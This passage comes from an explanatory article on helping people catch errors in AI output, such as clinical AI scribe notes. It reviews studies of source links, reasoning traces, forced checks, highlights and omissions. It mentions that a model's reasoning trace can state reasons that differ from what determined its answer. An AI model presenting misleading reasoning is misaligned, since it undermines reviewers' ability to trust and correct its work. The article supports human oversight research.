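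The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether citations led anyone to believe something false. Kim and colleagues did measure accuracy, asking 308 people eight yes-or-no questions on obscure facts, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each question came with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers were shown with an explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither. The pages were real, relevant and generally accurate.

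| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct decisions per 100 right and 100 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 89 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 95 |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 105 |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 103 |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, which is what a reviewing interface should do. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

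Again, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even with accurate pages open, they got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong. A link to a whole page leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence, and opening links roughly doubled the time per question, from 1.1 to 2.1 minutes.

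People were also more wary when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, including the one about Brazil. They agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in ChatGPT's answers, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap. Still, an interface could easily point out such contradictions, and readers could check them without opening anything else.

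### Retrieved passages and AI explanations

An interface can give reviewers evidence to assess for themselves, or it can give them someone else's judgement. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the 15 answers each person saw were wrong.

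One group had the full article. Another had three paragraphs that a standard search formula picked out because they shared the most distinctive words with the answer. The last group had an explanation, which the researchers presented as another AI's check of whether the answer was correct.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
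| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the facts (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at the first two rows would choose the explanations. The acceptance rates show what is wrong with that choice. If 30% of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people caught must be

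(accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

This works out at about 74% for the full article, 81% for the passages and 40% for the explanations. The paper's tests confirm that people with explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than the other two groups. They did well overall because they accepted nearly all the right answers. If only 3% of answers were wrong, as in the doctor's note, the same behaviour would give people with explanations the highest accuracy of the three groups, about 96%, but they would still miss most of the errors.

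The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, although it sometimes produced an objection instead. Explanations from a model prompted to look for errors might do better. However, people shown explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the articles or passages, but they did trust the AI that had extracted the facts more than the other groups did.

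All three groups did about equally well on simple facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, the group with the full article was the most accurate, although its lead over the group with passages was not statistically significant. Three paragraphs may not contain all the evidence for a summary, and people seem to have rejected some correct answers because they could not confirm them. An interface should therefore let the reviewer move from a passage to the surrounding text.

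### Reasoning traces

Some products show users the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or a summary of it. Earlier research has found that the reasons stated in this *reasoning trace* can differ from whatever determined the answer, even though the trace looks like a record of how the model reached it. A trace could still help reviewers if they could see its mistakes.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on people who could not easily solve the problems themselves. The participants were high-school graduates, 25 for each of five displays. They saw answers from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and received a small payment for every correct judgement.

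| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 54.2% without it, so the trace did not help people reject them. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support only part of that. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but not acceptance of wrong ones, so overall accuracy rose as much as it did when people saw arguments for and against. For reviewers whose job is to catch errors, the lack of improvement on wrong answers still matters most.

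Readers accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. The seven-point improvement is about seven judgements in 100, too few to be confident it would recur. The idea is promising because readers see possible objections without having to think of them.

Traces that people found helpful for understanding the answer evidently did more to convince them than to inform them. People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, although only half of all the answers were right. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged more answers correctly.

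Reasoning traces can work better when readers can check each step. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The problems included school arithmetic and logic puzzles, and the researchers planted a single error in some traces.

| Format | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct traces | Chosen as favourite |
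|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 96% | 8% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57% | 19% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 91% | 21% | 22% |

People found nearly every planted error when they were shown plain steps. The plan format was the most popular, but people using it found far fewer errors and raised more than twice as many false alarms. The results for each format rest on about 50 judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The contrast with the exam questions still makes sense. Anyone can check that 7 × 8 is not 54, but a step in an advanced physics solution may be as hard to check as the answer, in which case the trace only gives reviewers more text to accept or reject.

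### When a link helps

Links help most when opening and understanding the evidence takes a few seconds. If it takes 30 seconds to find the relevant moment in a recording, checking all 100 claims in a note takes 50 minutes. If a link cuts that to five seconds per claim, checking them all takes about eight minutes. The doctor may still not check everything, but each check is quick enough to be worth making even for a slight doubt.

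Links do harm when people treat their presence as proof. Suppose that without links the doctor finds 40% of the wrong claims. With links, the doctor finds 90% of the wrong claims whose links they open but only 20% of the others, because a linked claim looks as if someone has checked it. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on use. If x is the share of links the doctor opens, chosen at random, then

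share of wrong claims found = 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x)

The links do more good than harm only if the doctor opens more than about 29% of them. If the doctor opens 10%, which is close to the rate in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the doctor would find 27% of the errors and would be better off without links.

The doctor could instead use the detector's flags to choose which links to open. The sensitive setting described earlier flags about 12 of the 100 claims, including 80% of the wrong ones. If the doctor opened only the links on flagged claims, they would catch 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%, of the errors under the same assumptions. But the doctor might not open all of those links. People in an earlier experiment opened fewer links when they could see scores on the AI's reasoning steps.

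### Links in a commercial AI scribe

Abridge, an American company that sells an AI scribe to hospitals, calls its links Linked Evidence. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, the clinician opens the note in an editor and selects any text, and the software highlights the corresponding passage in the transcript. Double-clicking that passage plays the original audio. Abridge also offers the feature inside Epic, a widely used electronic record system.

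Doctors need the audio as well as the transcript to check a note, because the transcript is also AI output. If the speech recogniser got a dose wrong, they can only find the error by listening to the recording.

The clinician has to select the text first, so one who has no doubt about "10 mg" may never check its source. Other designs show the links from the start. In Traceable Text, a claim that is not blue has no matching passage, which warns the reader. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, states that its HealthScribe service links every sentence of a summary to the transcript. If even invented sentences have links, reviewers can't use a missing link as a warning. A hospital could test any of these products by adding "lungs clear" to the note of a consultation that included no examination, then checking what evidence the software shows, if any.

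Published accuracy figures for such products may measure something other than the links. HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet, reports that Abridge's system caught 97% of invented content, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, in a test the company ran on its own benchmark of more than 10,000 consultations. The test measured an automatic detector and did not measure how many of the remaining errors clinicians find with Linked Evidence.

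The closest independent evidence is the Traceable Text experiment, which tested a similar link on medical records. Its participants were mostly patients. They read short written records instead of transcripts with audio, and a question guided them to each error. A doctor signing the twentieth note of the day has more medical knowledge but less time, and no question to guide them to an error such as a wrong dose.

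## Making reviewers check before they approve

A doctor can sign a draft note that says "10 mg" without clicking the source link that would show the patient's "5 mg". Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link. A forced check requires the reviewer to complete a step before seeing or approving the output.

| Forced check | What the doctor must do about "10 mg" | How to get past it without checking |
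|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Enter the dose before the draft's dose appears | Guess |
| Wait | Let 30 seconds pass before the draft appears | Look at something else |
| Open the evidence | Play the linked moment in the recording | Start it and stop listening |
| Confirm each flagged span | Press "correct" or "wrong" beside the dose | Press "correct" every time |
| Write a reason | Type why the dose is right | Type anything |

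As the last column shows, software can compel an action but not the attention that should go with it.

### Why people skip checks

Researchers call these steps *cognitive forcing functions*. The idea comes from work on medical errors, where such steps include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a requirement to rule out an alternative. They interrupt a doctor's thinking at the moment of decision, whereas training tries to improve it in advance.

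The usual justification is dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Fast thinking takes little effort and works well for most everyday decisions, so people seldom switch to slow thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applies this to AI, arguing that people rarely analyse each suggestion and instead rely on a general impression of how good the system is. A doctor who has signed fifty accurate notes would then accept the next one because the earlier ones were accurate, without checking what it says about amlodipine.

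The effort of checking may matter as much as inattention. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. On this account, people skip a check when it takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Both causes can operate together, but they call for different designs. A 30-second wait might help an inattentive reviewer, but it doesn't make the dose easier to check.

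### The experiment with meals

Buçinca and colleagues introduced cognitive forcing as a way to design AI interfaces. They showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

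Three designs forced a step. In one, people answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Some people also worked without AI. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

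| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forced checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced checks cut over-reliance by a quarter. But people who saw a wrong suggestion still did far worse than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy barely changed. The three forced designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait.

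The average ratings in this experiment are only modest evidence that people dislike forced checks, though later papers often cite the experiment for that finding. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forced checks and 3.78 with the ordinary designs, not a significant difference. They did find the forced designs significantly more complex. The stronger evidence is a correlation: when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

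The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants into a high and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forced checks raised the share of people who got both choices right from 2% to 11% in the high half. In the low half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forced checks could widen the gap between the two groups. However, both halves improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the concern depends on the measure. The high half, which gained more in getting both choices right, rated forced checks significantly lower on trust and preference than the other kind of design, while the low half rated both kinds about equally.

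*AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. None of the study's three forcing interventions reduced the bias that AI recommendations caused, and they were especially ineffective for people low in need for cognition.

### Forced steps before editing an AI answer

Choosing one ingredient is much simpler than correcting a paragraph, where a reviewer can keep, delete or add words. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied this kind of work with 34 IBM employees. Each employee wrote replies to eight questions about company policy, such as hotel bookings and parental leave. For each question, they had a reference document and an AI-written answer, which they could use, edit or ignore. Four of the eight AI answers, which came from versions of Flan-T5, a 2022 Google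 model, contained hallucinations.

Each person worked with one of three interventions, which appeared in half of their tasks:

- **Formulate:** write a reply, then see the AI's answer beside it and choose, edit or combine the two.
- **Read First:** read the document before seeing the question and the AI's answer.
- **Highlighting:** see the sentences in the document that most resemble the AI's answer in colour.

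The researchers describe all three as forcing functions, although Highlighting doesn't require the user to do anything. Some users said it nearly always coloured the wrong part of the document.

Other members of the team scored the replies on six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness, accuracy and completeness. The average score was 5.77 when the AI's answer was sound and 4.34 when it contained a hallucination. None of the interventions significantly reduced this gap. The paper's introduction states that forcing functions improved quality overall, but that effect was not statistically significant either (p = 0.079).

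There may have been little over-reliance to prevent, because people were already rejecting most of the bad answers. They used some of the AI's text in 92% of tasks with a sound answer but in only 13% of those with a hallucinated one. Everyone also got hallucinated answers to the same four questions, so some of the drop in quality may be because those questions were harder. One was about the length of maternity leave, and the correct reply was that the document didn't give it.

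Twelve of the 34 participants used hallucinated text at least once, and some combined it with a correct reply. One answer told an employee that the company credit card could be used for a private hotel stay, then said to book with a personal card. A doctor would make a similar mistake in a clinical note by adding "patient reports 5 mg" but leaving "amlodipine 10 mg" in the medication list. Someone using Formulate first wrote that they did not have the information, then replaced this with the AI's false claim about retirement benefits. Writing an answer first lets people compare it with the AI's version, but they still have to judge which one to keep.

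### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a plan before or alongside the finished work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find its mistakes. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

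Before giving their final assessment, participants did one of the following:

- **Assumptions:** choose at least one step and say what the AI must have assumed, either from a list or in their own words.
- **What-if:** choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question.
- **No check:** press a button to proceed.

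People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from people given no check. Asking both questions brought no clear benefit over asking one, though people rated the combination significantly more helpful than either question alone.

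A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the no-check group (an odds ratio of 0.45). But the order of all four groups is exactly reversed, as is the difference between tasks with and without errors, possibly because the analysis counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. If so, the odds ratio would be good evidence for the assumptions question. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment supports asking about assumptions rather than hypothetical failures, but doesn't show whether either question is better than none.

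In separate interviews with 12 people, both questions prompted participants to return to source material they had skimmed or ignored. One person, who had not known how to begin checking a draft, noticed that a step relied on information missing from the source. This is probably the best argument for asking about assumptions, because the question gives the reviewer something specific to look for. A doctor, for example, might catch "lungs clear" by asking what examination the statement assumes.

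### Checking line by line without a verdict

*LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, describes a tool that puts prompts beside individual sentences of an AI search answer. The prompts, based on a list of common types of hallucination, encourage readers to check each sentence without indicating whether it is true. In a test in which 16 people each tried the different versions, the prompts significantly improved their ability to filter out distorted claims. The prompts also took more time and mental effort than a version in which another AI judged the answer.

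Readers may accept a wrong AI verdict as readily as a wrong answer, and the design avoids that problem. However, KAIST gives no effect sizes, and testing its claim that the tool builds lasting habits of checking would take a much longer study. Checking time would also grow with the length of the document, from perhaps ten sentences in a search answer to 100 claims in the doctor's note.

Gentler prompts can also change what people look for. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people who had seen such prompts while using an AI search tool. Several said the prompts led them to verify answers, and one student realised that they had not considered the teachers' point of view. Few found the prompts unhelpful. These self-reports show that participants found the prompts acceptable, but not how many errors they caught.

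### Does friction make people accept less of everything?

A forced check could reduce over-reliance merely by making the AI unpleasant to use. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) raise this possibility while reviewing how people rely on AI advice. They cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues that tested highlights, a reminder and advice that only implied its answer, and conclude that friction can change how much people rely on AI overall without helping them tell good advice from bad.

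The experiment with meals allows a rough test. Its figures for all questions combine the 75% where the AI was right with the 25% where it was wrong, so the accuracy when it was right must have been about

- ordinary designs: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 72%
- forced checks: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

When the AI was right, choosing correctly meant following its suggestion. This means that forced checks lowered acceptance of right suggestions by about five points and acceptance of wrong ones by 16. These estimates come from rounded averages, but they suggest that people became more selective as well as more cautious.

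The studies of generated text don't show that people generally accepted less of it either. In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, people used the AI's text about as often with the interventions as without them. In the study of plans, people with no check were the most likely to reject a sound draft, though the differences between groups were not significant.

Even a small loss matters when errors are rare. If the AI in the meal experiment had been right 97% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forced checks would have lowered overall accuracy from about 70% to about 66%. Those participants couldn't settle a doubt about carbohydrates from a photograph of a meal, but the doctor can check the dose against the recording. Checking a correct dose takes the doctor some time but doesn't have to lead to a wrong decision.

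In their review, Blanchard and colleagues help to explain this by separating *scepticism* (recognising that a statement may need checking), *verification* (checking it) and *reliance* (letting it affect the decision). Waiting can at most make people more sceptical. Someone who is sceptical but has no evidence can only accept the statement anyway or reject it on suspicion, and rejecting on suspicion produces a general fall in acceptance. Opening the recording at the right moment gives the doctor a way to verify the statement. A forced click guarantees at most an attempt at verification, which Blanchard and colleagues distinguish from successful verification.

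In the same review, Blanchard and colleagues suggest that awareness and policies may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to bypass. They cite a public database that had catalogued 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026, despite years of warnings and court sanctions.

### How clicks become routine

A compulsory click loses its value when the answer is almost always the same. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports that clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient. If the software asked "Is this the right patient?" before every order, clinicians could click "yes" without reading the name and would almost never cause a visible problem. After a few weeks, they would probably click out of habit, without considering the question.

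Approving AI drafts has the same structure. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day and has to confirm every claim confirms 2,000 claims, of which about 60 are wrong. If the doctor confirms only the claims flagged under the sensitive setting described earlier, there are about 240 to check, of which 48 are wrong. One in five then needs a correction, compared with one in 33, which gives the doctor more reason to keep reading.

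Evidence from clinical software is consistent with this account, though most of it concerns alerts rather than the approval of drafts. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, red alerts that clinicians had to acknowledge made little difference until Penda improved the software and coached its staff. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in decisions, cites research in which forcing functions may even have worsened automation bias, and links this to alarm fatigue among physicians.

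Removing checks altogether also has dangers. Swiss physicians surveyed for *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use* complained about both excessive and missing alerts. One reported that the record system accepted dangerously high doses for newborns. Another had reactivated a paused prescription for hydromorphone, a strong opioid, without noticing that a junior colleague had entered the wrong dose, and said a warning would have been very helpful.

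Interruptions can work when they are few and usually justified. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about a group of blood thinners. The researchers tested the alerts with users and included only those that reflected a clear consensus on prescribing. Clinicians changed the order after 83 of 243 alerts (34%), so they were not routinely dismissing them, though the percentage doesn't show how many changes benefited the patient.

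Some errors can be prevented without interrupting the reviewer. In the study of patient photographs, which covered more than 2.5 million orders, clinicians placed significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record showed the patient's photograph. The photographs took no extra time and added no alerts. The study was observational, so other differences between patients with and without photographs may have contributed. But a photograph gives clinicians information that a confirmation button doesn't, and they can notice the wrong face without deciding to check it.

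For AI drafts, this suggests asking for something the reviewer can get only from the source. A doctor can click a button marked "dose confirmed" without listening to the recording. The interface could instead play the relevant seconds and ask the doctor to type the dose, hiding the draft's "10 mg" until then so the doctor can't copy it. A habitual click would leave the box empty, and if the doctor typed "5 mg", the software could point out the conflict. Nobody seems to have tested this design on clinical notes, but it applies the answer-first method to one detail without making the doctor write the whole note. Planting errors in the drafts could show whether doctors still listen after a few months.

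### The time cost

Suppose one forced check takes 20 seconds, including the time to listen to the recording. Checking all 100 claims would take about 33 minutes, which is longer than the consultation. Checking only the 12 claims that the sensitive setting flags would take four minutes.

| | All 100 claims | The 12 flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | 33 min | 4 min |
| Time for 20 notes | 11 hours | 80 min |
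| Wrong claims among those checked | 3 | 2.4 |
| Errors caught if each check catches 90% | 2.7 | 2.2 |

Reviewers spend 29 more minutes per note and catch about half an error more, so each extra error takes nearly an hour to find. That could be reasonable for a chemotherapy order, but no clinic could spare the time for every note.

The table also overstates the benefit of checking everything, because its figures are calculated as if the hundredth check were as careful as the first. Even if the doctor notices none of the unflagged errors, the 12 checks catch 72% of all errors (0.8 × 0.9). Checking all 100 claims is therefore better only if the doctor catches more than 72% of the errors that way. A tired doctor who caught 60% would spend eight times as long and find fewer errors.

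### Forcing only the high-harm checks

Four minutes per note still adds up to 80 minutes a day, and some flagged claims hardly matter. A hospital could reserve compulsory steps for claims where an error could injure someone, such as doses and allergies, and leave the other flags as ordinary highlights. Suppose that ten of the 100 claims in the example note concern medicines or allergies. The detector flags 12 claims, four of them about medicines, including the amlodipine dose and the ibuprofen. It does not flag the claim that the lungs are clear.

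| Compulsory checks | Number | Time | Errors the doctor has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 100 | 33 min | Dose, ibuprofen, lungs |
| Every flagged claim | 12 | 4 min | Dose, ibuprofen |
| Every claim about medicines or allergies | 10 | 3 min 20 s | Dose, ibuprofen |
| Flagged claims about medicines or allergies | 4 | 1 min 20 s | Dose, ibuprofen |

The last policy requires the fewest checks, and in this example it covers the same errors as the two above it. But it depends on the detector. If the detector had missed the wrong dose, only a policy covering every claim or every claim about medicines would have required the doctor to check it. For a small number of dangerous details, a hospital might reasonably require a check whether or not the detector flags them.

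Research generally favours using forced checks selectively. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the most effective checks only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially, and Ashktorab and colleagues recommend forced checks when the AI is not highly confident. The second rule would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence, so the choice of when to force a check should depend on potential harm as well as uncertainty.

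Selective checks may also make people less careful elsewhere. In the IBM experiment, people assigned to Formulate used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks where they did not have to write a reply first, compared with 42% for people assigned to Highlighting in their tasks without highlights. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people saved effort on some tasks because the others had demanded so much. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and each group had only about 11 people, but the same could happen within a single note. A doctor who has just listened to the recording and typed in the amlodipine dose may feel that they have checked the note, and read "lungs clear" without verifying it.

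## Catching errors and omissions that carry no mark

A doctor who checks every flag still has to find the errors that the detector missed. In the example note, "lungs clear" has no flag, and the interface can't mark the penicillin rash because the note omits it. Flags may also make such errors harder to find by drawing the doctor's attention away from the rest of the note. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from studies of people searching images.

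### How marks narrow a search

Kneusel and Mozer review several experiments with medical images. In one from 1993, Krupinski and colleagues showed radiology residents chest X-rays with a circle around one region. The residents became better at recognising tumours inside the circle and worse at finding tumours outside it. The circles did not indicate whether a tumour was present, so the effect came from where they directed the residents' attention.

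In 2012, Drew and colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they searched for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy background that resembled a mammogram. Simulated software marked 75% of the targets and wrongly marked 10% of the other places. When the background hid the letters, people became more sensitive to targets in marked places and less sensitive to targets elsewhere. Their eye movements confirmed that they searched a smaller area.

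Accurate marks can still do more good than harm. As described earlier, they helped radiologists overall, but marks from a poor classifier made radiologists miss more of the abnormalities it left unmarked. Kneusel and Mozer cite a study of mammograms in which misplaced marks led to twice as many missed targets as no marks.

### Soft highlights

Kneusel and Mozer proposed replacing boxes with *soft highlights*. A box appears only where the classifier's confidence passes a cut-off, while a soft highlight tints the whole image, more strongly where confidence is higher.

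In one experiment, 90 people recruited online each searched 36 satellite photographs for McDonald's restaurants. Two-thirds of the photographs contained one. People found 44% of the restaurants when the photographs had no marks, 63% when they had boxes and 71% when they had soft highlights.

About a quarter of the restaurants scored below the cut-off and got no box. People found more of these with soft highlights than with either of the other displays. They missed no more of them with boxes than without marks, although earlier studies had led the researchers to expect that they would. One possible reason is that people heard a buzzer after every wrong click, a signal doctors don't get, and the search continued, so anyone who clicked on an empty box knew at once to look elsewhere.

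In a further experiment, people submitted one answer before learning whether it was right. Without marks, they found 18% of the restaurants, compared with 29% with boxes and 34% with soft highlights. Both kinds of mark also led to more false reports on photographs without a restaurant. On a measure combining correct and false reports, soft highlights were only marginally better than boxes (p = 0.057).

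Soft highlights probably work partly by giving some colour to places just below the cut-off. Confidence shading is the equivalent for text, but it has not yet had the same success with reviewers. Shading also can't help with an error that the detector rates as almost certainly correct, because reviewers are least likely to look at the palest text.

### Marks in the wrong place

Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants had up to five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a fault. A simulated AI system first announced whether the mould was faulty. In half the trials, a red box also showed where the system had supposedly found the fault.

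The researchers ran two experiments with 30 people each and made the faults harder to see in the second. The table shows how often people wrongly passed a faulty mould:

| What the system did | Experiment 1, verdict only | Experiment 1, with boxes | Experiment 2, verdict only | Experiment 2, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the fault, box in the right place | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
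| Reported the fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault, so no box | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |

Misplaced boxes significantly increased errors in both experiments. In the second, people searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds with a misplaced box, compared with 2.6 seconds without one, and the share of trials in which they looked at the actual fault was 54% instead of 75%. Many apparently saw that the bar in the box was fine, concluded that the system was wrong and passed the mould.

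A misplaced box led to about as many errors (54.1%) as no box on a fault that the system had missed (50.9%). Errors rose so steeply because people without boxes could use the correct announcement that the mould was faulty, while the misplaced box led others to discount it. If software can tell that a note probably contains an error but not where, warning about the whole note may therefore be safer than flagging a guessed location.

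The boxes still helped overall. Correct boxes far outnumbered misplaced ones, and total errors in the second experiment fell from 24.3% to 12.5%. But two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, whereas very few claims in a clinical note are wrong, so most flags in a note fall on correct claims.

Finding one error can also lead a reviewer to stop looking for others. Müller and colleagues cite a related study in which a few participants stopped looking for further faults once the system had highlighted one. A doctor who corrects "10 mg" might likewise feel that they have found the note's only error.

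### Does the same happen with text?

Several programmers in the code-completion experiment said they assumed unmarked code was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that programmers who saw highlights based on other people's edits left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged. This figure gives only limited support to what the programmers said, because those who saw no highlights left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged.

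The second figure includes the tokens that the highlights would have marked, which were the ones most in need of correction. A fair comparison has to leave them out. The paper's other averages imply that the highlights covered about 23% of the tokens, and programmers without highlights left 53.5% of these unchanged. For the remaining tokens, the share they left unchanged must have been about

(79.3 − 0.23 × 53.5) ÷ 0.77 = 87%

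This is the same as the rate with highlights, so the marks do not seem to have reduced editing elsewhere. The results for the base 7 program are similarly inconclusive, since about as many people missed its unmarked special case with highlights as without them.

The translation experiment by Sarti and colleagues also showed little sign of harm. Translators corrected about the same share of the planted errors that one detector had missed whether or not they saw its highlights, though there were only three such errors.

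The programmers and translators had to produce a finished text, so they had reason to work through all of it. A doctor who only has to sign a draft can skip more. Readers also normally go through every line in order, whereas people searching an image have to choose where to look next. A reader can see "lungs clear" and still miss the error, because the words look normal and the error appears only when they are compared with the recording. If flags narrow attention in text, they may do so mainly by changing which statements people check, even when people read everything, and eye tracking alone would not detect this.

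For these reasons, the image studies justify caution about unmarked text, but their percentages don't carry over to clinical notes.

### Omissions in notes from three AI scribes

Even a perfect detector leaves omissions unmarked. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model searched the resulting 565 notes twelve times, eleven times for particular kinds of error and once for errors of any kind. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.

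Two AI reviewers then read each note and transcript, with instructions to reject a proposed error if they could defend doing so. One reviewer was the same model that had proposed the errors, and a third model settled disagreements. The models confirmed 618 findings in 31.3% of the notes. Different searches could find the same error, so the researchers' estimates of distinct errors range from about 265 to 529.

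Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, far below the 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The review process explains much of the gap. The reviewers confirmed 24.6% of the proposed inventions but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. They could check an invention against the transcript, but to confirm an omission they had to judge what the note should contain. They also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, the reason for 10 of 40 rejections the researchers examined.

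To measure how much the standard mattered, Fox and colleagues had 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, reviewed again. The new instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if minor.

| Reviewer | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error | Omissions among confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if possible | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
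| Milder model, told to reject if possible | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Stricter model, told to review leniently | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

The same notes can therefore look mostly sound or almost all faulty, depending on the standard used. Two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests that the strict standard undercounts errors. A hospital comparing scribes needs to know which standard produced each error rate.

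The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. In one case, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription without any allergy status. Another 53 findings, all from one product, were diagnoses that the clinician told the patient but the scribe left out of the note. The census did not measure how many of these errors a clinician would have caught before signing.

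### Why automated judges overlook omissions

Software could look for omissions before the doctor does. The usual tool is an *LLM judge*, a second language model that compares the note with the transcript and reports problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the same team, tests how well such a judge finds missing facts. The team also uses an LLM judge in its own work.

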